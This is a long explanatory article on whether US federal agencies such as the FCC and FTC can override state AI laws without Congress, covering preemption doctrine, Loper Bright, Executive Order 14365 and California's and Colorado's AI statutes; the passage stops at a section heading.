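# Can US federal agencies override state AI laws without an act of Congress?

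## What an agency needs before it can displace state law, and what Loper Bright changed

Congress and the fifty states can both regulate artificial intelligence (AI), but the states have passed most of the laws so far. Colorado passed a statute against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. California and New York followed in 2025 with laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans. President Trump's administration considers the result a burdensome patchwork and wants a single light national standard. When Congress declined to provide one in 2025, the administration turned to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and cable services; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices; and the Department of Commerce, which distributes federal broadband money. The main statutes behind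 these efforts date from 1934, 1914 and 2021, and Congress wrote none of them with state AI laws in mind. The dispute is over whether they still give the agencies power to override those laws.

### Preemption and its kinds

Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption. *Stepping In* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, sorts preemption into three kinds.

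Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute which state laws it displaces. The federal law on employee benefit plans, for example, supersedes any state law that relates to a plan it covers. Courts infer conflict preemption without such text when nobody could obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. Field preemption is also implied, and occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves the states no room to regulate. Immigrant registration is one such subject. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for immigrants to fail to carry their federal registration papers, even though federal law already required them to carry the papers. Congress has passed no comparably thorough law on AI, so the argument over agencies is about express and conflict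 preemption.

Federal agencies, like Congress, can preempt state law. In *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), a case about the technical quality of cable television signals, the Supreme Court read "Laws of the United States" in Article VI to include regulations that an agency properly adopts under a statute. The Court also said that an agency does not need express permission from Congress to displace state law, as long as it acts within its lawful authority. An agency could therefore preempt state AI laws even if Congress never mentioned state law, but only if Congress had given it power over the subject.

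### Power, force of law, conflict

To uphold an agency's claim that it has preempted a state law, a court must find that Congress gave the agency power over the conduct in question, that the agency used that power in a legally binding form, and that the binding act conflicts with the state law.

Suppose a state requires every company that trains a large AI model to publish its protocol for testing the model for dangerous capabilities, and lets the state attorney general fine companies that don't. A federal agency wants to displace this law.

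The leading case on an agency's power to displace state law is *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). Telephone companies recover the cost of their equipment gradually, through depreciation charges that customers pay as part of their rates. The FCC wanted the companies to write equipment off faster and ordered the states to use its depreciation schedules even when they set rates for calls within a state. It argued that one section of the Communications Act of 1934 required it to prescribe depreciation charges, and that slower state schedules would in any case frustrate the federal policy of increasing competition. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments because another section denied the FCC jurisdiction over charges and practices "in connection with" service within a state. The FCC also cited the Act's opening section, which sets the goal of a rapid and efficient national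 telephone network, but the Court replied that a general statement of purpose could not outweigh a specific limit on jurisdiction.

The Court concluded that "an agency literally has no power to act", let alone to preempt the law of a sovereign state, until Congress confers power on it, and states now cite this principle. An agency must therefore show that it has authority over the subject before it can argue that a state law frustrates federal policy. In the invented case, the agency must find a provision that reaches the testing and disclosure practices of AI developers. Without one, it cannot preempt the state law, however badly that law interferes with national AI policy.

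If there is such a provision, the agency must still act with the force of law, as it does when it adopts a regulation after public notice and comment. A press release or a policy statement (guidance that binds nobody) is not enough. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), a case about drug warnings, the Supreme Court tied preemption to agency action that has the force of law. If the agency merely announces that the state's publication law is bad policy, or that it reads an old statute as inconsistent with that law, the state law remains in force.

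Even when an agency has made a formal decision, the justices can disagree about whether it displaces state law. In the Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a Missouri man with cancer had won a verdict because the weedkiller Roundup carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without one. Seven justices held that the approval displaced the Missouri claim. They reasoned that it imposed a binding federal requirement, since a manufacturer must use the approved label or face penalties. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented. She pointed out that, by statute, EPA's approval is only preliminary evidence that a label is lawful, and argued that such a decision cannot carry the force of law.

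The agency's rule must also conflict with the state law. If the rule requires developers to disclose a few basic facts, a company can comply with it and also publish its full protocol as the state requires, so both laws survive. If the rule instead forbids publishing test details for security reasons, no company can obey both laws, and the state law is preempted. The case is harder if the agency requires a short list of disclosures and explains that it kept the list short to spare developers anything more. The state law would then obstruct a balance the agency struck deliberately. An agency that wants to preempt state law will usually try to write its rule this way, and it may well succeed if it has valid authority.

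### What the Court decided in 2024

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, named after a 1984 case. Under that rule, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judge thought another reading was better. The dispute arose because the National Marine Fisheries Service wanted the owners of herring boats to pay for the federal observers who sail with them, and the statute did not clearly say whether it could require this. The majority found Chevron deference incompatible with Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on review of agency action, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. Judges must now use independent judgment to find the best reading of a statute.

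An agency's opinion still carries some weight after *Loper Bright*. Jack Beermann, a legal scholar who had urged the Court to overrule *Chevron* years before, reads the decision as a return to the factors of *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Under *Skidmore*, a court gives an agency's view as much weight as it is persuasive, which depends on how thorough the reasoning is and whether the agency has been consistent. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026), a study of the Court's first full term after the decision, lists how much weight this amounts to in practice among the questions that *Loper Bright* left open. But an agency that first claims in 2026 that a statute from 1914 or 1934 overrides state AI laws can hardly point to a long and consistent practice.

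There is an important exception when the best reading of a statute is that Congress meant the agency to choose. Congress may have told the agency to define a term, to "fill up the details" of a scheme, or to do what is "reasonable" or "appropriate". The court must then respect the agency's choice, but it decides for itself how far the delegated authority extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within those limits.

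### Did Loper Bright create the obstacle?

Agencies already had to show delegated authority before preempting state law at least 38 years before *Loper Bright* was decided in 2024. Discussions of the administration's plans often overlook this history and treat that decision as the obstacle. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that took the preemption side in the Roundup litigation, notes that the majority opinion never mentions preemption and does not change the legal force of what agencies do under real statutory authority.

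Even under Chevron, courts did not have to accept an agency's bare opinion that state law must yield. The Supreme Court refused to do so in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine had lost an arm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug incorrectly, and she won damages in a state lawsuit because the drug's label did not warn strongly enough. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had said in the preamble to a rule on label format that such lawsuits obstructed its work. The Court did not defer to that statement, because Congress had not authorized the FDA to preempt state law directly and agencies have no special expertise in deciding which state laws the Supremacy Clause displaces. The FDA's account of how state suits affect its program could carry weight if it was persuasive, but the Court gave it none because it reversed the agency's older position without giving the states a chance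 to comment.

*Loper Bright* made a narrower change by ending *Chevron* deference to an agency's reading of the limits of its own power. The Court had required that deference in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013). The Communications Act requires cities to act on applications for wireless towers within a reasonable time. The FCC set that time at 90 or 150 days, depending on the type of application, and two Texas cities argued that Congress had never given it authority to interpret the provision. A majority held that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable view even on that question. Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote the *Loper Bright* opinion eleven years later, argued in dissent that a court should decide for itself whether Congress gave an agency interpretive authority before deferring to the agency.

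In the invented case, suppose the agency's statute covers "communications services" and it is unclear whether an AI model is one. Before June 2024, the agency could argue that the court had to accept its answer if that answer was reasonable. The agency still needs delegated authority, as it did in 1986, but the judge now decides whether the statute grants it without having to defer to the agency's reading.

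*Loper Bright* took less from agencies than it may seem, because *Chevron* deference was already shrinking. Since *United States v. Mead* (2001), courts had generally given that deference only to agency action with the force of law, so a policy statement would not have qualified. For the largest questions, the Court had also introduced a rule that worked against agencies.

### Major questions and the presumption in favor of the states

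Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance needs clear congressional authorization, and a plausible reading of the text is not enough. The Court formally adopted the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), where it held that an instruction to set "the best system of emission reduction" did not authorize EPA to push the country's power plants from coal towards wind and solar. It noted that Congress had repeatedly considered such a program and declined to enact it.

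State attorneys general could argue under this doctrine that a federal rule displacing every state's AI laws would be a large step, taken under statutes that no one had previously read to permit it, in an area where Congress has refused to act. A defender of the agencies could answer that the doctrine arose to stop regulators from imposing huge new burdens, while preemption here would lift them. That is partly right about the cases so far. But courts applying the doctrine ask whether the agency has the power to act, and taking a subject away from fifty legislatures is a considerable power whether it adds burdens or removes them.

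States also invoke the presumption against preemption. In fields that states have traditionally governed, such as health, safety and consumer protection, courts assume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it made that purpose clear. This presumption gives states only limited help against federal agencies. In *New York v. FERC* (2002), a dispute over electricity transmission, the Supreme Court said that the presumption applies when the issue is whether a particular state law conflicts with federal law, but not when the issue is how far the federal agency's own authority extends. On the latter issue, a court must still "be certain that Congress has conferred authority". The Congressional Research Service also describes a stricter rule, that Congress must be "unmistakably clear", but this rule has mostly protected the way states run their own governments. It could protect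 a state law on how the state's own departments may use AI, but probably not one that regulates private developers.

A 2025 decision, *McLaughlin v. McKesson*, may matter more in day-to-day litigation. Under the Hobbs Act, anyone who wants to challenge certain agency orders, including most FCC orders, must go to a federal court of appeals soon after the agency issues them. Many lower courts had concluded that if nobody did so in time, trial judges in later cases had to accept the agency's reading of the law. The Supreme Court rejected this by 6 votes to 3 in *McLaughlin*, a case about junk faxes. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, district courts in civil enforcement proceedings must determine the meaning of the statute themselves, with "appropriate respect" for the agency's view. So if the FCC issued an order against the invented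 publication law, and the state later sued a developer in federal court, the developer could not treat the FCC's interpretation as binding on the court.

### The case that broad delegations survive

Adam Crews, who has represented the FCC in court, argued in 2024 that the end of *Chevron* would leave that agency relatively unscathed. *Chevron* rested on the fiction that when Congress leaves a gap in a statute, it wants the agency to fill it. The FCC does not need that fiction, because Congress expressly told it to make such rules as the public interest requires. These provisions cover telephone service and radio and, on his reading, information services such as internet access. Under *Loper Bright*, courts must honor delegations of this type.

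This is the best reply to anyone who thinks the 2024 decision settles the matter against the agencies, and the Roundup case supports it. Durnell cited *Loper Bright* to argue that EPA's label rules went beyond its statute. The Supreme Court rejected this in one paragraph because Congress had empowered EPA to write regulations to carry out the pesticide law and had expressly directed it to judge labels. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Monsanto, Loper Bright, and Preemption*, the law professor Josh Blackman had asked before the ruling whether agencies would still get deference on preemption without Chevron, and he doubted that Monsanto could find the votes. Monsanto won seven votes, but the majority did not need deference, because the statute also expressly forbade states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Court therefore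 did not reach Monsanto's implied preemption argument, and most of the difficulty with state AI laws concerns implied preemption.

Crews thought the greater danger was that a court might find a power to make rules in the public interest too general to clearly authorize anything major. That had just happened to the FCC. In August 2024, a federal appeals court blocked its net neutrality rules, which bar internet providers from favoring some traffic over other traffic. The court found that the rules probably raised a major question and that the FCC's general rulemaking power was not specific enough to authorize them. Crews also worried that courts might strike down broad delegations as unconstitutional transfers of legislative power. That risk has eased somewhat since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's subsidy program for telephone and internet service against such a challenge.

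Turčan (2025) goes much further than the courts have, arguing in *The Bogeyman of Environmental Regulation* that implied preemption by agencies no longer has any legal basis. If an agency needs clear words from Congress to regulate power plants or wetlands, and gets no deference on what those words mean, then it should also need clear words to override a state. Turčan was writing about climate lawsuits and suspected that the justices might drop their own principles once states were the ones burdening industry. State AI laws would test the justices in the same way. Justice Thomas raised a more basic doubt in a separate opinion in the Roundup case. He observed that only the Constitution, treaties and laws count as supreme under Article VI, and that agency action is "difficult to fit" among them. On his reasoning, agency action can preempt state law only if it is itself law, which would mean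 that agencies are legislating. He conceded that, so long as courts treat regulations as binding, states should probably not force companies to violate them.

No majority of the Court has adopted either position. *City of New York* remains good law, so an agency with authority over AI developers could still preempt state law by ordinary regulation, even if Congress has said nothing about state law.

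### From Congress to the executive order

Congress could have avoided all of this by passing a preemption clause, and its leaders tried twice in 2025. In May the House approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of the budget bill called the One Big Beautiful Bill. A bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress to object that the bill would suspend state protections without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate tied a revised version of the moratorium to broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it.

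That vote helps the states' legal case somewhat, because the Court in *West Virginia* considered what Congress had declined to enact. But it offers limited support. A senator could oppose a moratorium that came without a federal standard and still favor a federal standard, and a vote in 2025 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 1934.

The White House published its AI Action Plan three weeks later. It advised federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds, and asked the FCC to examine whether state AI regulation interferes with its duties under the Communications Act. The plan thus relied on agencies, as the administration would again later. In November, House leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill. This time 36 attorneys general wrote in protest, and the leaders gave up in early December.

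On December 11, 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order instructs federal officials and does not bind the states. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the think tank LawAI, stresses that it neither preempts any state AI law nor could. Its instructions are these:

- The Justice Department is to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that the Attorney General considers unlawful.
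- The Commerce Department is to list "onerous" state AI laws, and to withhold from the listed states, as far as federal law allows, some of the money in BEAD, the $42.45 billion broadband program that Congress created in 2021.
- The FCC is to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The FTC is to issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful output.
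- All agencies are to review whether they can deny discretionary grants to states with disfavored AI laws.

Trump also told two of his advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt such laws. Bullock thought the most likely outcome by far was that it would not pass.

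## The FCC: can a telecommunications statute reach AI laws?

The FCC had taken up state AI laws before Trump signed the order. On September 30, 2025, under its chairman Brendan Carr, it published two documents on state and local obstacles to building communications networks, one about wires and cables and the other about wireless equipment. They mostly concern permits, fees and antenna sites, but the FCC also asked about AI in each. The wireline document is a notice of inquiry, which gathers comments before an agency proposes any rule. Its AI question is a single sentence, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight. The FCC observed that AI was beginning to play "a bigger role in the provision of communications services" and asked whether it should examine state and local rules "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" on the ground that they were "prohibiting or effectively prohibiting"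 wireline service.

### Carr's case

Section 253 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996 to let new companies compete with local telephone monopolies, bars state and local requirements that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone's ability to provide a telecommunications service. If the FCC finds, after public comment, that a requirement does this, the agency "shall preempt" it. The FCC therefore has an express instruction from Congress to displace state law, which most agencies lack. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr relies on this instruction. He told a Politico summit that the FCC can step in when a state or local law blocks "modern infrastructure", according to Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, an analysis by the telecommunications lawyer Harold Feld.

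The FCC has interpreted Section 253 broadly before. In 2018 it ruled that a local requirement has a prohibitive effect if it "materially inhibits" a company from improving its service or introducing a new one, even where customers already have coverage. It used that test to limit the fees and delays that cities could impose on small antennas. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026), a federal appeals court upheld the 2018 rulings in nearly all respects. Carr cites them as his model. The test applies regardless of the local law's subject, so Section 253 can displace a zoning code even though it isn't a telecommunications law. Carriers now use AI to run their networks, so a state law that restricts AI may also restrict the service they provide.

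Industry groups took up the argument. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association of telecommunications companies, urged the FCC to extend its use of Section 253 beyond construction permits to limits on the AI that carriers use to detect fraud, route calls and answer customers. Crenshaw (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, also supported the inquiry. The CPAC Foundation's Center for Regulatory Freedom made the broadest argument. It said that a state duty to complete AI studies, audits or disclosures can amount to an indirect moratorium, according to the summary of its filing in *Reply Comments of the States of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawai’i, Illinois* (States of California et al., 2026). That reading would expose much state AI legislation to preemption.

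For wireless networks, Carr adds Section 332, part of which bars states and cities from regulating the "placement, construction, and modification" of wireless facilities in ways that prohibit mobile service. In the September 2025 wireless proposal, the FCC reasoned that AI helps operators use scarce radio spectrum efficiently, a goal Congress wants the FCC to promote. It was less sure that this gave it authority over state AI rules, and asked commenters to "provide legal theories" for that authority. The FCC added that request after the draft, according to Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Releases Adopted NPRM Proposing Reforms to Streamline Tower and Wireless Infrastructure* (2025).

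The FCC could also try to preempt a state law without showing that it blocks telecommunications service. Its ancillary authority lets it act on matters related to those Congress assigned to it when it must do so to carry out an assigned duty. The FCC has used this authority to displace state regulation of internet phone calls.

Under a more ambitious theory, a federal decision not to regulate can override state law just as a federal rule can. In 2004 the FCC classified Free World Dialup, an early internet calling service, as an information service, and said that utility-style state regulation would almost certainly conflict with its policy of leaving such services alone. Congress had declared in 1996 that the internet should stay "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for seven states from Arkansas to North Dakota, accepted the FCC's reasoning.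 In *Minnesota Public Utilities Commission v. FCC* (2007), it upheld an FCC order that displaced Minnesota's regulation of internet calls, partly because companies had no practical way to separate in-state calls from interstate ones. In *Charter v. Lange* (2018), it held that state regulation of any information service "conflicts with the federal policy of nonregulation". Read literally, that would override nearly every state law on chatbots.

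### What Section 253 protects

On December 17, 2025, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia answered the inquiry in *Reply Comments of the States of Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware* (2025). Two of the attorneys general are Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026).

The attorneys general argue mainly from the Act's definitions. Telecommunications means transmitting information the user chooses, between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. An information service offers a capability to generate, store, transform or retrieve information through telecommunications. A chatbot that composes an answer generates and transforms information, and so does software that ranks products on a shopping site. AI is therefore at most an information service, over which the FCC has little direct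 power. The attorneys general conclude that Section 253 does not apply to laws about AI.

Section 253 could still reach some AI laws, because the test is whether a state law stops a carrier from providing telecommunications, even if the law is about something else. If a state required a human to approve every automated decision about routing network traffic, no carrier could run a modern network, and the FCC would have a good case against the law regardless of how AI is classified. But the definitions do defeat Carr's looser suggestion that the FCC can protect AI as a form of modern infrastructure.

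The attorneys general have a better argument against the narrower claim about carriers. A federal appeals court held in *Sprint v. County of San Diego* (2008) that a challenger must show an actual or effective prohibition, not merely a possible one. The states' AI laws deal with deepfakes, rent-setting software, consumer scams and notices that a customer is talking to a machine. It is hard to see how any of these laws would keep a telephone company out of a market. The industry comments treat rules about AI, a tool carriers use, as if they were rules about the service carriers sell.

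The attorneys general also call the inquiry too vague to support any ruling. The FCC did not define AI, name a state law that it might preempt, or identify any carrier that such a law had hindered. They warn that if the FCC could override every law that applies to software using AI, it could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who files a brief full of invented citations. The complaint has force because the FCC suggested in the same document that it could declare a whole category of state laws inconsistent with Section 253. But the objection is procedural, and the FCC could fix the problem by publishing a proposal that defines AI and lists the laws it would preempt. It would still need to show that those laws have an effect on service.

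Section 332 gives the FCC even less support. In a January 2026 filing by the States of California et al., nineteen attorneys general pointed out that the paragraph Carr relies on is about where companies put wireless equipment. A law on deepfakes does not regulate that. Another paragraph of Section 332 bars states from regulating mobile companies' rates and entry into the market, but lets them regulate the other terms of mobile service.

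### Would California's SB 53 fail?

Carr has mentioned California's laws as possible targets, and SB 53 is the best known of them. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

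To preempt SB 53 under Section 253, the FCC would have to identify a telecommunications service that the law prohibits. OpenAI and Anthropic do not carry telephone calls, so the FCC would have to argue that the paperwork makes their models more expensive or delays them, and that carriers that buy the models run their networks less well as a result. *Sprint* ruled out this kind of speculative effect. SB 53 does not limit how a carrier uses a model, and developers do not need California's approval before releasing one.

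The theory that disclosure works as a moratorium is also weak. Under the FCC's definition, a local rule is a moratorium in practice when it causes delay so unreasonable or indefinite that carriers stop applying for permits or cannot deploy equipment. Requiring a company to publish a safety framework does not cause that kind of delay.

California would have two more defenses. Section 253(b) preserves competitively neutral state requirements that are necessary to protect public safety and welfare or consumers' rights. The attorneys general fairly object that this makes states justify their laws, but a law about catastrophic risk has a strong claim to the exception. Section 253(d) also limits the remedy, because the FCC may preempt only "to the extent necessary" to correct the violation. If a telephone company trained a frontier model and proved that SB 53 obstructed its network, the FCC could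 relieve that company of the obstruction, but every other developer would still have to comply.

### A supporter of preemption who expects the FCC to lose

Lawrence Spiwak, president of the Phoenix Center, a research group on communications policy, supports a single national framework for AI, but in *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?* he finds it "highly unlikely" that the FCC can preempt state laws. He notes that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted nearly 145, and he argues that a patchwork on that scale raises costs and slows innovation across the economy. He doubts the FCC's authority because Congress gave it express power only to remove barriers to entry in telecommunications, and AI is a general-purpose technology.

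Much of Spiwak's evidence comes from an earlier attempt to read the same statutes broadly. In 2015 the FCC, then under Democratic control, tried to override Tennessee and North Carolina laws that restricted city-owned broadband networks. It relied on Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which directs it to encourage advanced networks by removing "barriers to infrastructure investment". The FCC argued that Congress did not have to mention preemption because everyone knew it was one of the agency's tools. In *Tennessee v. FCC* (2016), a federal appeals court rejected that argument because Section 706 did not clearly state that the FCC could override a state's control over its own cities.

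The precedent is not as close as Spiwak suggests, because the court applied the stricter rule for federal interference in a state's own government, and that rule probably does not cover a law like SB 53. The attorneys general have the same problem when they quote the "unmistakably clear" standard. But Section 706 now looks like a weak basis for other reasons. The first Trump administration's FCC treated it as a statement of policy that conferred no power, and in 2025 the FCC said only that Section 706 "informs" the use of Sections 253 and 332.

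Spiwak also worries that an FCC win could lead to more AI regulation, which the administration doesn't want. To preempt state AI laws, the FCC would have to persuade a court that the Communications Act covers AI, and a later commission could use the same reading to regulate AI. He would rather have Congress pass a preemption statute quickly.

### Preemption after the FCC gives up its power

The main test of the theory that a federal choice not to regulate displaces state law came over net neutrality. In 2018 the FCC classified broadband as an information service, repealed its net neutrality rules, and barred states from imposing equivalent or stricter ones. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the classification but struck down the bar on state rules. Congress had placed the FCC's regulatory powers in the parts of the Act that cover telephone, radio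 and cable service. The FCC gave up the authority that *Louisiana Public Service Commission* requires for preemption when it moved broadband out of those parts.

Judge Stephen Williams's dissent is the best defense of the theory. He thought it perverse that an agency could shield heavy regulation from the states but not a deliberate choice to regulate lightly. He argued that the FCC kept its power over broadband because it could always reclassify the service and regulate it again, and that a decision not to use that power was still a judgment that states might frustrate.

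Two other appeals courts sided with the majority. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit let California enforce a net neutrality law that largely copied the repealed federal rules. In *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), the Second Circuit upheld a New York law requiring internet providers to offer low-income customers basic broadband for $15 a month, or faster service for $20. Because the FCC had no power to set broadband rates, the court saw no federal rate decision that New York's law could obstruct.

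Then in January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, in *Ohio Telecom v. FCC*, undercut Williams's argument too. The Biden administration's FCC had reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service. The court, using its own judgment as *Loper Bright* required, held that the best reading of the Act makes broadband an information service. The FCC's loss gave internet providers what Republican commissioners had long wanted, but it also helped the states. If the statute settles the classification, the FCC no longer has a choice between heavy and light regulation for preemption to protect. The case for preempting state AI laws is weaker still, since the FCC has never claimed authority to regulate AI.

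The Eighth Circuit's decisions are still precedent, and they give the administration real support. The attorneys general's insistence that AI is an information service even helps the administration in that circuit, because *Lange* treats state regulation of information services as preempted. However, *Lange* was about telephone service over the internet, and its broad sentence would also preempt ordinary state consumer laws for websites. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019, Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, doubted that a policy of nonregulation is "Law" under the Supremacy Clause. He returned to that doubt in the Roundup case.

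In *Mozilla*, the court rejected only a blanket ban on state rules. It said the FCC could still invoke conflict preemption if it explained how a particular state practice undermined the surviving parts of the 2018 order. Williams replied that the majority's reasoning made any such conflict unimaginable, and for AI laws he is close to right. The 2018 order concerns internet access, so a state law would have to interfere with the order's treatment of broadband to conflict with it. A duty to publish safety tests for an AI model does not do that.

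The FCC cannot rely on ancillary authority either, because it must tie that authority to a specific duty that Congress assigned, and a general wish for a national AI policy is not one. Feld adds in his analysis for Public Knowledge that courts have confined this authority to the transmission itself. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the court held that the FCC could not require copy-protection technology in television sets, because the sets would apply it after the broadcast had arrived. An AI model likewise processes data before or after a network carries it.

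Feld also argues that AI may no longer be an information service. The definition requires delivery "via telecommunications", and online AI now travels over broadband, which the Sixth Circuit says is not telecommunications. The argument is clever but probably wrong, since the same court observed that "everyone agrees" that websites offer information services. Even if Feld is wrong, the FCC gains nothing, because classifying AI as an information service gives the agency no general power to regulate it.

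### The disclosure standard in the executive order

Section 253 could not support the federal disclosure standard that Section 6 of Executive Order 14365 asks the FCC to consider. Section 253 lets the FCC remove a state barrier, whereas a disclosure standard would place a new federal duty on AI developers. The order names no statute that would authorize such a standard. Feld considers the FCC's broadest powers, over unreasonable practices in telecommunications and over radio, and finds that neither fits.

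The nearest precedent may be a rule that the FCC kept when it repealed net neutrality in 2018. The rule required internet providers to disclose how they manage traffic, and the court upheld it in *Mozilla*. The FCC based it on Section 257, which concerns market barriers facing small businesses in telecommunications and information services. The FCC could argue that AI developers also offer information services. But it would be using a provision about small businesses to regulate some of the largest companies in the world, on matters such as dangerous model capabilities that have nothing to do with network access. Under the major questions doctrine, a court would probably require clearer authorization from Congress.

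The order gave the FCC 90 days from the Commerce Department's publication of its list of onerous state laws to open the proceeding. The FCC does not appear to have opened it by early December 2026. Its preemption work that year dealt with more traditional subjects. In March it overrode some state rules on retiring old telephone services, and Commissioner Anna Gomez said the FCC's order did not reach consumer protection laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Adopts Copper Retirement, Call Center Onshoring Orders*.

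The AI question also seems to have dropped out of the wireline proceeding. On June 25, 2026, the commissioners turned the inquiry into proposed rules, FCC's *Build America* (2026). Under these rules, a state or city would presumably violate Section 253 if it took more than 120 days to decide on a permit, and fees would have to stay close to the government's actual costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's detailed account of the rules mentions no proposal or question about state AI laws. The last comments were due on November 5.

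One part of the proposal could still matter for AI. The FCC tentatively concluded that Section 253 protects any network capable of carrying telecommunications, even if its owner also sells other services over it, and cited state regulation of broadband rates as an example of a rule that might be unlawful. This reasoning might avoid the obstacles in *Mozilla* and *James*, because the FCC would not need power over information services if it could protect the telephone service that shares their wires. The FCC might use the same reasoning against a state AI law that burdened such a network, but that would not protect an AI developer that owns no network.

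## The FTC: does the federal ban on deception override state AI laws?

The FTC starts from a stronger position than the FCC because it clearly has power over AI companies. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and covers almost every business, including those that sell chatbots or hiring software. But to override a state AI law, the FTC must also show that the law conflicts with a general ban on deceiving customers, and so far it has argued this only in a draft of a nonbinding document.

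In Section 7 of Executive Order 14365, Trump ordered the FTC to issue a policy statement on state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC missed its deadline of March 11, 2026. On July 1 it released a proposal, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and asked for comments by July 31. Congress designed the FTC for five commissioners from both parties, but the vote was 2 to 0 because only two commissioners were left, both Republicans.

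### From deception to preemption

The FTC has used the same three-part test for deception since 1983. A claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers, judged from the standpoint of a reasonable consumer. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC argues that AI companies have promised "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. It cites advertising such as xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and a finding that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. The FTC reasons that users therefore expect a system to pursue the goals they give it, and that a company may be deceiving them if it secretly trains the system to pursue other goals. Its example is a developer that distorts answers to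 factual questions to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices". Hallucinations, which are false answers caused by technical limits, do not count as deception under this theory.

The company's motive is irrelevant, so wanting to comply with state law is no excuse. But a company can avoid deception by disclosing that its system puts other goals ahead of the user's. The FTC would not accept a sentence buried in the terms of service, or a single notice that later advertising obscures. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change the expectations of both customers and the people a company uses the system on, such as employees.

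The FTC's preemption argument is only a few sentences long. The FTC concedes that its Act "does not expressly preempt state law" and relies on conflict preemption instead. It reasons that if a state law required a company to deceive its customers, that law would obviously conflict with the federal ban on deception. That is surely right, but the FTC needs an example of such a law, and it discusses only Colorado's. In its press release, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado "appears to coerce companies" into altering outputs to advance the state's ideology.

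### Colorado's two laws

Colorado has passed two AI acts. Trump's order is about the first, and the FTC's proposal is about the second. The first act, passed in May 2024, gave AI companies a broad duty to avoid outputs that could cause a disparate impact, which is a disadvantage to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The duty extended to harm caused by a customer's own foreseeable use of the output. Trump's order singled out this act as one that could "force AI models to produce false results". The act never took effect. Colorado repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026, seven weeks before the FTC published its proposal.

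The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives people rights and disclosures when companies use automated systems to make decisions about them, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. In another change, the act measures bias in housing, employment and lending against existing federal and state civil rights laws, as Kevin Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the FTC's previous chair, explains in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). Using those laws makes it harder to describe the act as Colorado's own ideological program.

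The FTC acknowledged in a footnote that Colorado had "materially revised" the law but said the new version "poses many of the same concerns". According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's reason is that an AI company can still be liable for discriminatory outcomes that its customers cause. This liability does give developers a reason to adjust their products in advance, but it does not require them to deceive their customers.

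### A hiring tool under both laws

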